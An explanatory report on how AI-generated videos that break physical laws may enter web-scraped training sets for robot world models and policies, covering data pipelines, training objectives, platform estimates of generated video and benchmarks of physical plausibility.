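# Physically Impossible AI-Generated Video in the Training Data of World Models and Robot Policies

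## How web video trains robots, and what counts as contamination

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) writes it as a function, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. A robot policy is a model that turns what a robot senses, and often an instruction, into motor commands. Developers of both now tend to start with web video because recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive, while footage of people handling objects is plentiful.

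Generative AI models now make some of that footage, and technical reports often call it AIGC, for AI-generated content. These clips sometimes contain physics violations, which are events that could not happen in the real scene they appear to show, such as an object vanishing or hovering. Contamination means generated video entering a training set that its makers intended for recordings of the real world. Whether this happens often enough to matter is a separate question from whether it changes any robot's behavior, and the amount of evidence on the two differs greatly.

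### One clip through the pipeline

In a hypothetical eight-second clip, a hand reaches for a cup on a kitchen counter, and the cup starts to rise a few frames before the fingers close on it. This kind of error is familiar. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of generated robot videos, states the rule that nothing should start moving until the robot has touched it. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) shows a metal spoon moving with a gripper that has not clearly closed on it. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 video models on robot scenes, and each got its two lowest marks for contact and support.

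Suppose someone uploads the cup clip to a video site. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, describes its data handling in detail, so we can use it to trace what would happen to the clip. Its crawl uses a topic tree with tens of millions of end points under four headings: people, robots, general scenes and physical phenomena. Filtering then removes corrupted files, duplicates and anything under five seconds, which leaves several million hours of video. The cup clip is eight seconds long, so it would stay in.

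Software then cuts the videos into single shots. The team keeps pieces of 5 to 40 seconds and splits longer ones into 20-second lengths. The software misses about 20 percent of the cuts, which stay inside clips treated as continuous. At a missed cut, a cup can jump from table to sink between two frames, even though a camera recorded both.

Filters then score each clip for visual appeal, motion, sharpness, on-screen text, unsafe content and similarity to clips already in the pool. A detector (a classifier that estimates whether an AI generator made the clip) adds another score. If the detector misses the cup clip, the other filters are unlikely to remove it, because they favour sharp, well-lit clips with smooth motion, and none of them checks whether the fingers touched the cup before it moved. *Kairos* names first contact and grasp closure as events that future filters should pick out, but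 the aim is to find informative clips, and such a filter might well select this one. A vision-language model then writes a caption, presumably something like "a hand lifts a cup", which pairs the faulty motion with an ordinary description.

The model trains on the surviving clips in three stages. Stage I is physical pretraining, the broad training that comes before any adaptation to a robot. The model trains on still images, then on open-world video of increasing resolution and length, up to 241 frames or about 15 seconds. It learns how things tend to move, but not yet how a robot acts on them. Stage II adds on the order of 100,000 hours of human activity, including first-person footage, as well as robot video, so that the model learns how people organise a task. Stage III adds recorded robot actions. A second network, which predicts actions, starts from weights interpolated from the video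 network, and the two train together on a joint loss.

The cup clip would enter at Stage I, or at Stage II if the tagging software labels it as human behaviour. Later robot recordings show real objects responding to real grippers, which should correct the error. But learning rates shrink as training goes on, and *Kairos* chose its Stage II settings partly to preserve what the model learned in Stage I. Those settings would preserve mistakes as well as correct physics. The design alone doesn't show which effect is stronger, and *Kairos* leaves closed-loop trials on real robots to future work.

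1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) describes how a video model can control a robot, in this case the company's humanoid home robot, NEO. 1X took a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on web-scale data, trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video, and then fine-tuned it (trained it on a smaller, more specific dataset) with 70 hours of robot data. Given an instruction and a camera frame, the model produces a rollout (a predicted sequence of future states), which here is five seconds of video showing NEO doing the task. An inverse dynamics model, which infers what action took a scene from one frame to the next, extracts the movements from the video, and the robot carries them out.

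If the rollout shows the cup rising into an open hand, the extracted movements may raise the robot's open hand and leave the real cup on the counter. 1X had close to zero success when it executed visibly bad rollouts, and it admits that good-looking ones can still get contact or geometry subtly wrong. It says some of the misses happen because models learn depth poorly from single-camera video, which could happen without any generated clips in the training data.

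### What a robot uses the model for

NEO's arrangement is one of several. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys them, and for this report they can be grouped into three uses. The floating cup does a different kind of damage in each.

A model trained on video can also generate training clips. It makes videos of a robot doing a chore, an inverse dynamics model labels them with actions, and a policy trains on the labeled videos as though a person had steered the robot. If the cup rises too early in one of these videos, the policy trains on that timing error as part of a demonstration.

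The model can also be a planner or a simulator. As a planner, it predicts where each candidate action would lead, and the robot takes the most promising one. As a simulator, it lets a developer score a whole policy before risking any hardware. In both uses, the model's error becomes a false forecast, such as a predicted grasp that works when the real one would miss. Yang and colleagues warn that undetected violations can distort judgements of whether an action is feasible and safe.

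A video model can also supply the starting weights for a policy. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) further trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan, a generator trained on web-scale video, to produce video and motor commands together. The resulting policy, DreamZero, controls a robot at about seven updates a second. Larger video backbones produced better predicted video and better actions, and the researchers conclude that the policy's quality is limited by the quality of its video generation. That makes inherited physics errors more worrying. DreamZero reduces this concern by replacing its predicted frames with real camera frames after each burst of movement, so one mistaken forecast does not feed the next.

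*One from Infinity* (2026) distinguishes planning with a fixed world model, which requires computation every time the robot acts, from fine-tuning the model into a policy. This difference also matters for contamination, because fine-tuning may overwrite what the model learned from the web, while a fixed model keeps it.

### Predicting pixels or predicting a representation

Kairos, DreamZero and NEO's model all predict a compressed code from which a decoder can rebuild the pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, instead hides patches of a video and trains a model to predict the internal representation of each hidden patch, which is the list of numbers that an encoder network computes from it. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass, and keep what is predictable,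 such as the path of a moving object.

After the model had trained on more than a million hours of internet video, under 62 hours of robot recordings were enough to add a component that predicts the effect of actions. That is more than 16,000 hours of web video for every hour of robot data. Robot arms in two labs that had contributed no data then picked up and placed objects by using the model to plan their movements.

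This method could plausibly ignore the shimmering textures that give some generated clips away, but it would still learn from false motion, because it is designed to capture things like the path of a cup through the air and the moment it starts to move. V-JEPA 2 itself is largely unaffected because its videos come from datasets published between 2017 and 2022, before photorealistic generators were in wide use.

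### What the training objective rewards

Kairos and DreamZero both learn by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind most video generators. Take a training clip in compressed form, $x$, and a block of random noise of the same size, $n$. Blend the two, with a share $t$ of noise, to get $b = (1-t)\,x + t\,n$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $t$ and a condition $c$, such as a caption or a first frame, and has to predict the direction that leads from the clip to the noise. Once it can do that, it can start from pure noise and travel the other way, arriving at a new clip. The loss is the squared error of its predictions, averaged over clips, conditions, noise and values of $t$:

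$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \| v_\theta(b, t, c) - (n - x) \|^2$$

The formula has no term for gravity or contact. Its only standard of correctness is $x$, the clip. When $x$ is the cup clip, a network lowers its loss by predicting a cup that rises early, and a network that predicted the fingers closing first would score worse. (V-JEPA 2 has a different loss with the same property, since an encoder computes the targets from the clip itself.)

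*On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the best possible solution on a finite training set. At every point, this solution is a weighted average of the directions towards the training samples, and following it can only produce training samples. *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same observation. A model with a perfect training score would therefore reproduce its training clips exactly, including the cup clip.

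Real networks fit their training data imperfectly, and anything new they generate comes from that imperfection. Bertrand and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on between 10 and 10,000 small photographs. With few images, it memorised them; at around 3,000, it could no longer fit them all and began to generate images of its own. Because the experiment used photographs rather than video, the same threshold should not be assumed for world models. Still, it shows that what a network generates beyond copies depends on how it fails to fit its data, and the loss does not push those failures towards obeying physics.

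The loss does respond to frequency. If 2 in 100 training clips with a similar opening frame and caption show the early rise, a model that matched its data perfectly would generate it 2 times in 100. But if generated clips have a recognisable look, a network can learn to predict floating cups only in clips with that look, leaving its predictions for ordinary camera footage unchanged. Only experiments can show whether it will, because the formula doesn't determine this.

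*Kairos* acknowledges that flow matching does not directly optimise regret, its term for the extra physical failures (drops, collisions, failed tasks) that a robot could have avoided by planning from the full history instead of a model's compressed state. It relies partly on the choice and ordering of data to compensate, and contamination degrades that data.

### Contamination and its lookalikes

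The word "synthetic" is too broad here. The cup clip is accidental contamination because the developers wanted camera footage, the clip was unlabeled, and nobody on the team knows it is in the training data.

Developers also add generated video on purpose. After Stage I pretraining, *Kairos* refines its model by having several generators make a video from the same prompt, scoring the results, and training the model to prefer the best over the worst. A video of a cup floating in midair is useful as the rejected example, provided it scores low enough to be rejected. The developers know where each clip came from and can check or remove it.

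Simulator-rendered video is computer graphics whose motion comes from a physics engine or an animator. Physics engines have explicit rules for contact, but Mei and colleagues note that they simplify the physics and simulate cloth and other soft materials poorly. The general web data described in the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* excludes AI-made images and videos because of their physical inconsistencies. The robot and driving data, however, deliberately includes simulated arms, simulated traffic, and clips that an automated pipeline converted from human demonstrations into robot ones. A developer's figure for "synthetic data" therefore doesn't measure how contaminated the set is.

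Real footage can also mislead. In a reversed video, spilled milk climbs back into the glass, and in a magic trick, a magician lifts a cup on a thread. The hidden cuts in the Kairos clips are another example. A detector for generated video should let all of these through because a camera recorded them, and the training loss treats them like any other clip.

A physics violation in a world model's output is weak evidence about what was in its training set. A model that generates floating cups may have learned to do so from AI-generated clips or from footage of magic tricks, or it may have fit its data badly. The earliest video generators violated physics when the web held almost no generated video to train on.

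### The links that evidence must establish

The invented clip can cause a real robot to fumble only if five things are true, and showing that one is true does not show that the next is.

1. **Generated clips are in the crawl.** A count of generated video on some platform helps only if developers collect from that platform, and did so after the generators arrived. V-JEPA 2's older datasets mostly fail this condition.

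2. **The clips violate physics.** A generated clip in which the fingers close first is still contamination by definition, but it teaches nothing false about cups.

3. **They survive filtering.** Exposure counts here more than volume. Assran and colleagues drew about 19 percent of their training samples from a YouTube collection that supplied the great bulk of their hours. Down-weighting, which means sampling a suspect clip less often in place of deleting it, works through the same lever.

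4. **They alter the learned dynamics.** Since models float cups for other reasons too, the telling comparison is between two models whose training differs only in the generated clips.

5. **The change reaches a robot's behaviour.** Fine-tuning may erase it, or the task may never depend on it. Feedback matters as well: a robot that checks its cameras after every short movement, as DreamZero does, has a chance to notice that the cup is still on the counter, while one that executes a full five-second rollout may finish the lift with an empty hand.

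## Counts of generated video on YouTube and TikTok, and what they imply for scraped datasets

The first question is whether the crawl contains generated clips at all. YouTube and TikTok are best placed to know, but neither seems to publish the share of its uploads that is AI-generated. The public counts come from outsiders, and most measure what viewers see, which can differ greatly from what people upload.

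### What a new account sees

The most widely quoted count comes from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026, Kapwing staff opened a new TikTok account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos (59 percent) to be "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI-made content. They had run the same test on YouTube for the *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21 percent) were AI-generated. Kapwing says TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but the tests were seven months apart, so the date may explain some of the gap.

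Staff judged the TikTok clips by eye. A clip counted if its visuals were obviously AI-generated, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a script and voiceover that clearly came from AI. The second kind could consist entirely of camera footage, which isn't contamination in the sense used here. But a convincing fake would pass as real, and a carefully made AI video might not count as slop. The 59 percent figure could therefore overstate or understate the share of generated video. Kapwing doesn't describe a second rater or any check on how often raters agreed, and as a company that sells video tools, it has an obvious commercial interest in publishing a startling number.

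The figure in Tubefilter's *Nearly 60% of videos recommended to new TikTok accounts are AI slop* (2026) also comes from a single account, as Search Engine Journal points out, although the title uses the plural. TikTok adjusts a feed to what its user does, so 500 clips from one account are not 500 independent draws. A second account in another country might have been shown quite different videos.

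Kapwing's other count is more useful for thinking about datasets. Staff checked 10,742 videos on the pages of popular TikTok tags in 20 categories. The share of slop was 57.4 percent for children's videos, 35.0 percent for science and education, 33.8 percent for health, 33.5 percent for history, and under 2 percent for fitness, music and fashion. An overall average would mean little, because children's videos alone make up 2,000 of the 10,742.

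### Counts of search results and of uploads

Academics and campaigners have counted more carefully, though on older data. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics looked at the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* that about a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, with far fewer on Instagram. Two people coded each post independently, without seeing its labels or hashtags, and after a trial round they disagreed on about 4 percent of posts. More than 80 percent of the AI content was photorealistic. However, the count includes still images, such as those in slideshows, which contain no motion that could be physically impossible.

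*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) is the only study that comes close to counting uploads. The researchers worked out how TikTok numbers its posts, then requested every possible number for chosen periods, a method that finds over 99 percent of posts. They estimate that users created 269 million posts on 10 April 2024. In a sample of one minute from every hour of that day, 0.5 percent of the posts still available carried TikTok's tag for AI-generated content. The tag also covers AI audio, images and filters, which raises the figure, but the researchers found untagged AI posts too, so they call 0.5 percent a minimum. The data is more than two years old, a long time for this technology.

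Kapwing reports that TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. TikTok announced its labeling policy in May 2024, and at 269 million posts a day, users would have made nearly 150 billion posts from then to November 2025. The labeled videos are roughly 0.9 percent of those posts. Stanusch and colleagues found labels on only around half of the AI content in their search results, and if that holds across the platform, the true share is nearer 2 percent. That is far below 59 percent, although it is an average over 18 months and the share at the end was probably higher.

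The number of videos that AI services generate puts a rough upper limit on the share of TikTok uploads that could be generated. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that text-to-video services will make between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, 3.8 billion of them from xAI's Grok Imagine. The estimate combines their own monitoring of two services with the totals that six other providers disclose. If people posted every one of these videos to TikTok once, on top of the 2024 volume of roughly 98 billion posts a year, they would make up between 6 and 9 percent of the total. In practice, many generated videos are never posted, and others go to other sites. The share could still exceed this limit, because people repost clips and the estimate leaves out talking-head avatars and AI editing of real footage. Even so, it is hard to see how most TikTok uploads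 could be generated.

### How a small share of uploads fills a feed

A feed can be mostly generated while uploads are mostly not, because recommendation is a form of selection. Let $p$ be the share of uploads that are generated, and let $k$ be the number of times a generated upload gets selected for each time a camera-made one does. The generated share of whatever comes out of the selection is then

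$$s = \frac{pk}{pk + (1 - p)}$$

A feed that is 59 percent generated requires a $k$ of about 70 if $p$ is 2 percent, but only about 6 if $p$ is 20 percent. The feed alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Kapwing acknowledges that "only Google can answer" whether the algorithm or the volume of uploads explains its YouTube result.

A $k$ as high as 70 is plausible because attention on TikTok is very uneven. In the one-hour sample that Steel and colleagues collected, the most common view count was around 100 and the mean was about 2,500, so a small number of posts get most of the views. TikTok also fills a new account's feed with popular videos for a broad audience until it learns what the user likes, and people who make AI videos in bulk are trying to make that kind of video.

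### The forecast of 90 percent

A much larger estimate, that 90 percent of online content would be synthetic by 2026, has circulated for years. It comes from a report by the EU's police agency, Europol. The report, *Facing reality?* (2022), attributes the estimate to "experts", but its footnote cites only Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*. A biography of Schick published by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, gives the book's predicted date as 2030. In an interview published in Schaefer's *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (2021), Schick gave the opinion, without citing any measurement, that within five to seven years it would be increasingly evident that all content was "wholly or partially generated by AI".

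Europol also defined synthetic media as anything that AI had generated or manipulated, which would include footage altered by a phone's beauty filter. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gives Europol's forecast as 92 percent, which is higher than the original figure.

The claim was never a measurement, and it should be rejected as a forecast too. Now that 2026 is nearly over, people compare it with counts of text. The marketing agency Graphite put AI's share of new online articles at 52 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows*. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports signs of AI generation in one in three new web pages. Neither figure can be used to estimate AI's share of video, because video costs far more to generate than text.

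### From uploads to a training set

Developers of world models also select clips, and the same formula applies if $k$ is how many times as often a pipeline keeps a generated clip as a real one. With $p$ at 2 percent, a pipeline that keeps generated clips a quarter as often as real ones produces a dataset that is 0.5 percent generated, while one that keeps them five times as often produces a dataset that is 9 percent generated. Selection matters this much because developers keep such a small part of the video that exists. At an average length of 20 seconds, the posts from that day in April 2024 would come to about 1.5 million hours. The Kairos pipeline, described in the previous section, kept several million hours from its entire crawl.

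The share of generated video in a scraped dataset depends mostly on when the footage was crawled. HowTo100M, a collection of narrated instructional videos from YouTube, came out in 2019 and can contain almost nothing from modern generators. Panda-70M came out in 2024, but its makers cut its clips from videos in a dataset published in 2021, so a recently published dataset can consist of old footage. Many training sets mix old collections with a fresh crawl, which lowers the overall share of generated video. If a 2026 crawl is 10 percent generated and supplies a fifth of the training samples, the share over the whole set is 2 percent. The Kairos developers, who crawled the web themselves, say that generated video is increasingly common there.

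A late crawl also misses videos that are no longer available. By the time Steel and colleagues collected the posts from one hour of TikTok, only about 5 million of the 12 million were still available, because users had deleted or hidden many of the rest and moderators were withholding others. The first video on Kapwing's test account was AI-generated and seems to have disappeared since. If platforms and users remove slop faster than other video, a crawl made months later will find less of it.

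The share of generated video in a scraped dataset also depends on how the crawler finds videos. Sampling uploads at random would give something like the 2 percent estimated above. A crawler that searches by topic gets ranked results, and in the AI Forensics test about a quarter of those contained AI imagery. The Kairos crawl was built around a tree of topics, which sounds closer to searching than to random sampling. A crawler that follows chosen channels would probably collect either very little generated video or a great deal, since accounts that specialise in AI content posted over 80 percent of the AI material that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok.

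The share of generated video in a scraped dataset could depend more on topic than on anything except the date. Robot developers mostly want footage of people using their hands, and Search Engine Journal observes that Kapwing's lowest rates were in categories built around on-camera presence or physical demonstration. This suggests that rates may also be low for cooking and repair videos, but doesn't prove it, since the lowest figures are for fashion, music and fitness. A crawl that also covers physical phenomena, as Kairos's does, may collect more slop, because searches for those would presumably return videos from a category like science and education, where Kapwing judged 35 percent of videos to be slop. The figure for children's videos is less relevant, because much of that material is cartoons (97 of the 100 videos under #cartoonkids were slop), which a developer who wants realistic footage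 would discard anyway.

A minimum clip length probably helps the developer keep generated video out of the dataset. Generators typically make clips several seconds long, and people who post AI videos often string them together. Once software has cut such a video into single shots, a five-second minimum removes the shortest ones, and a twenty-second minimum would remove most of the rest, along with a lot of fast-cut human footage. Cutting can also split one upload into real and generated clips. In the first round of TikTok data from Stanusch and colleagues, 60 of the 183 posts with AI imagery also contained ordinary material.

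The same property makes it important whether video is counted by uploads or by hours. A 20-second TikTok and an hour-long cooking video are one upload each, but the cooking video is 180 times as long. Generated video could therefore make up a far smaller share of the hours in a training set built from long YouTube videos than a count of uploads would suggest.

The effect of requiring a minimum resolution is harder to guess. It would remove old phone footage, which is real, and keep crisp output straight from a generator. But Stanusch and colleagues note that much of what circulates on social media is blurry or low-quality, and a generated clip that people have copied and reposted several times may be removed too.

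Deduplication can also raise or lower the share of generated video. In the same study, 31 percent of the TikTok results were duplicates across searches and countries, and dropping repeats removes viral real clips as well as viral fakes. AI channels often publish variations on one idea. Kapwing describes an Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, with over 500 videos of a lifelike monkey, many with identical set-ups. A filter that looks for exact copies would keep all of these because their pixels differ, but one that compares content more loosely could remove all but a few.

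### Audits of actual datasets

These conclusions about datasets are all inferred from counts on the platforms. A more direct method would be to draw clips at random from a named video dataset and count the generated ones. Nobody appears to have published such a count, although one could easily be in the appendix of a technical report.

The nearest comparison is LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned images scraped from the web and used to train many image generators. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Alemohammad and colleagues as having found measurable contamination of the set by synthetic images, but gives no percentage that could be applied to video. LAION released the collection in early 2022, a few months before Stable Diffusion let anyone with a decent graphics card generate images. Generated images had therefore entered a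 web-scale dataset while they were still fairly rare, and video crawls made in 2026 draw on a web where generated clips are much more common than generated images were then.

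## Tests of whether generated video obeys physics

Researchers have built well over a dozen benchmarks to measure how often generated clips break physical laws. On most of them, even the best generators fail a large share of the tests, but on at least one, a robot world model has a perfect score. The results differ mainly because the benchmarks measure different things.

### Kinds of violation

Each benchmark has its own categories, but six kinds cover most of the reported errors:

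- Object permanence: things appear from nowhere or vanish. Motamed, Culp and colleagues, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, describe a generated video in which a burning match enters water and a candle appears and lights.
- Gravity: things float, or fall in the wrong way. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhyWorldBench*, show an apple that hangs in the air and then suddenly drops as the camera moves.
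- Collision and contact: solid things pass through each other. In a video from Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, a robot's hand goes straight through a tape dispenser.
- Conservation of matter: the amount of stuff changes. When droplets merge, the new drop should have the volume of the old ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured this in videos from eight models, and the best scored 62 out of 100.
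- Deformation and fluids: rigid things bend, brittle things don't break, or liquids flow wrongly. Gu and colleagues show a glass cup that falls off a table and lands intact.
- Cause before effect: something responds before anything has acted on it, like the cup that rises before the fingers close. In another PhysicsLENS video, a glass moves although nothing touches it.

The kinds overlap. Among the faulty videos that Milkey and colleagues collected, 66 percent had more than one kind of violation.

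### Comparison with a filmed experiment

For the Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or just the last frame of that segment, usually with a text description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

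Software then marks where movement occurs in the real video, $M_{\text{real}}$, and in the generated one, $M_{\text{gen}}$, and divides the area where both show movement by the area where either does:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Two similar scores account for when and how much things move, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the match between two real takes sets the maximum score. Their overlap averages 0.678, which counts as 100 percent. The best model overall scored 0.204, or about 30 percent of that.

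In the first results, now out of date, Google's VideoPoet had a combined score of 29.5 percent, and OpenAI's original Sora came last of eight models with 10.0 percent. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Motamed and colleagues showed it pairs of real and generated videos, it identified Sora's only 55.6 percent of the time, barely above chance. They conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, although with only eight models they could easily have missed a moderate link. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which went against its instructions but is not physically impossible.

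*Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), found more problems of this sort. Of the 198 test prompts, 69 were unclear, and 59 of the filmed references contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the researchers corrected the prompts, references and scoring, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third of six models, and another model fell from fourth to last.

*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports that its own model scored 45.5 percent on the corrected benchmark, the highest of 17 models in a September 2026 comparison. The gain since VideoPoet is hard to judge because the same videos score higher under the new formula.

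Physics-IQ is too strict in one respect for judging contamination. A generated ball that rolls slightly faster than the filmed one loses points, although real balls roll at different speeds and a world model would learn nothing false from the video.

### Ratings by people and by models

Most benchmarks have no real footage to compare the generated videos with, so someone has to judge them. Gu and colleagues ran 1,050 prompts through 12 models from 2024 and early 2025. Crowd workers then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the right objects and event appeared and whether the right physical consequences followed. The best model, Pika 2.0, met both criteria in 26.2 percent of its videos.

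The other 73.8 percent were not necessarily physically impossible, because a video also failed if it didn't match its prompt. Pika showed the right objects and event in only 52.1 percent of videos, and about half of those also had the right physics. If a prompt calls for a falling glass and the glass never falls, the video fails without violating physics. When the researchers asked for wine with reversed gravity, they got a still image of an ordinary glass of wine, which doesn't match the prompt but is physically possible.

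The models had particular trouble with sudden events. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of prompts, one describing an abrupt change and the other a softened version of it. The 12 models depicted 22.1 percent of the abrupt changes correctly and 42.1 percent of the softened ones. Footage of hands is likely to have the same problem, because a grasp is also an abrupt change, in which an object at rest starts to move when the fingers close.

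RBench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, uses vision-language models to score generated videos of robots. Each of 25 generators made three videos from each of 650 starting images with instructions. In January 2026, Wan 2.6 had the highest score, 0.607 out of 1, while Sora 2 Pro scored 0.362. Wan 2.6 scored 0.723 on four-legged robots but 0.546 on handling objects. These scores combine physics with task completion, stability and smoothness, so they do not measure the share of videos that obey physical laws.

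RBench's ranking of ten video generators had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by 30 human participants. But AI judges do badly on individual videos. Milkey and colleagues found that ten vision-language models scored a plausible video above an implausible one 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. RBench can still rank generators well because it averages nearly 2,000 videos for each, so errors on single videos can largely cancel out, but a filter that has to keep or reject each clip doesn't benefit from this averaging.

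*PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on IntPhys 2, a set of paired videos from simulated scenes. In each pair, one video is possible and the other breaks a basic rule, such as that hidden objects continue to exist. The judges' accuracy ranged from 49.6 to 59.8 percent.

PhysTrace uses a model to describe what should be visible in each two-second window, given what has happened so far. Software measures how well each description matches the frames and flags the window with the worst match as the likely violation. The method identified the impossible video in 67.2 percent of pairs. Without the history of earlier windows, that fell to 50.4 percent, about the same as guessing. The comparison with the other judges somewhat favors PhysTrace, because it compared two videos, whereas they had to classify each one alone.

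### Changing only a hidden property

A video can look right and still be wrong for the object it shows. An empty box and a box full of books may look identical but respond differently to a push. Milkey and colleagues built PhysicsLENS to test for this problem. They took 80 starting frames from public robot datasets and wrote a normal description for each. For 30 of them, they also wrote a version that changed only a property not visible in the image, such as weight, stretchiness, surface condition or the thickness of a liquid. Four generators made one video per description, and people rated the videos.

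When the description included a hidden property, raters found 47 of 119 videos mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not reflect the property. For example, all four generators showed tea described as "similar to molasses" pouring like ordinary tea. Of the 28 videos that did reflect the property, 15 were implausible in some other way. In one of these, a tape dispenser described as extremely heavy correctly stayed put, but the hand went through it.

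A small version of MAGI produced 21 of the 34 plausible videos that ignored the property. It often left the robot almost motionless, which looks plausible because nothing happens. Without that model, 13 of 26 plausible videos ignored the property, which is still half, but the sample is small.

This kind of failure probably matters less for scraped data than for planning. Videos are usually posted without their prompts, so a captioning model will label the tea video "tea", and the pour is correct for tea. A robot that uses the same generator to predict what happens when it pushes a heavy box will get a prediction for a box that looks the same but may have a different weight.

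### Measuring the motion

Gao and colleagues avoid both filmed references and judgements of plausibility by measuring whether a video fits a physical law. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 40 tasks. If a ball leaves at 45 degrees and lands at the height it started from, for instance, its greatest height should be a quarter of the distance it travels. This holds at any speed, and software can check it in pixels. For most measurements, an error $e$ becomes a score through

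$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

where $a$ sets how quickly the score falls. A vision-language model also scores whether objects stay consistent and the experiment is visible. That part contributes up to 15 of the 100 points, and a video that does badly on it gets no points for physics.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first of eight models with 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. The weakest, CogVideoX 1.5, had 18.81. The averages hide enormous differences between tasks:

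| Task | What should happen | Seedance 2.5 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | Water settles at the same level | 97.0 | 93.1–99.0 |
| Floating ice melts | Water level stays the same | 95.6 | 0–95.6 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | Water level falls | 15.0 | 0–15.0 |
| Droplets merge | Total volume stays the same | 58.3 | 0–62.0 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 29.5 | 18.0–34.5 |
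| Equal balls collide | Total momentum stays the same | 25.4 | 5.0–26.1 |

The measurements seem sound. Animations that the researchers programmed to obey physical laws scored 97.5 on average. For pairs of AI-generated videos, the scores matched a human rater's ranking 51.6 percent of the time, counting ties. Human raters agreed with each other 56.6 percent of the time, so people evidently also find these videos hard to rank.

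### How a model can pass one test and fail another

The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* reports perfect physics-adherence scores for its model on WorldModelBench, a rated benchmark that includes robot scenes and checks for a short list of gross errors, such as floating objects and solids that pass through each other. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Milkey and colleagues tested Qwen-RobotWorld, so their results don't contradict its score, but they do show why a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

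Free fall is the clearest example of generated video that looks consistent but violates physics. Every free-fall video in the October benchmark passed the consistency check because the ball didn't turn into something else and moved smoothly downwards. But the average score was 26.6 because the ball didn't speed up as a falling ball should, an error that a rater looking for floating objects would miss.

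A model can also pass a test without getting the physics right if the task happens to suit its default behavior. Seedance scored 95.6 for melting ice but only 15.0 for ice with a stone inside, which is the score for perfect consistency and no correct physics. A generator that always left the water line unchanged would pass the first task and fail the second, so the high score is weak evidence that Seedance models buoyancy. The motionless MAGI robots benefited in a similar way, receiving the highest plausibility ratings of the four generators. On the prompts with a hidden property, they completed only 6.7 percent of the tasks.

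Qwen-RobotWorld's result should therefore count as good evidence that it avoids obvious errors on that benchmark's prompts, but as weak evidence that it gets timing, force or weight right, which a robot also needs.

### What causes the violations

Some physics errors come from the way generators work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, looked inside a small version of Wan 2.1 while it generated a video of a falling basketball. The model removes the noise in 50 steps, and the ball's path is largely settled after about five. Before that, each frame contains several possible positions for the ball.

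The model coordinates an object's path across frames through attention, the mechanism by which each patch of the video draws information from other patches. Because of how the model encodes position, a patch draws mostly on the same place in other frames. If a few frames place a ball in mid-air early in generation, neighbouring frames become more likely to place it there too. In one failed video, a lower, more plausible position for the ball was the leading candidate at the second step but not by the third. In the finished video, the ball bounced in the air and stopped there.

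Li and colleagues weakened this pull during the first five steps, and the model's physics score on VideoPhy, an older rated benchmark, rose from 29.5 to 39.9 percent. That supports their explanation, but rewriting the prompts alone raised the score to 44.3 percent, and doing both raised it to 58.9 percent. The researchers attribute most of the gain from prompts to better instruction following. They worked mainly with one small model and started from one simple scene, so the attention flaw is best seen as one cause among several.

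It is an important one for this subject, because a model with that flaw could float basketballs after training on nothing but camera footage. Older, clean data was not enough for V-JEPA 2 either: Yoo and colleagues found that two versions of it did no better than chance at telling possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. (Those scenes are computer graphics, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

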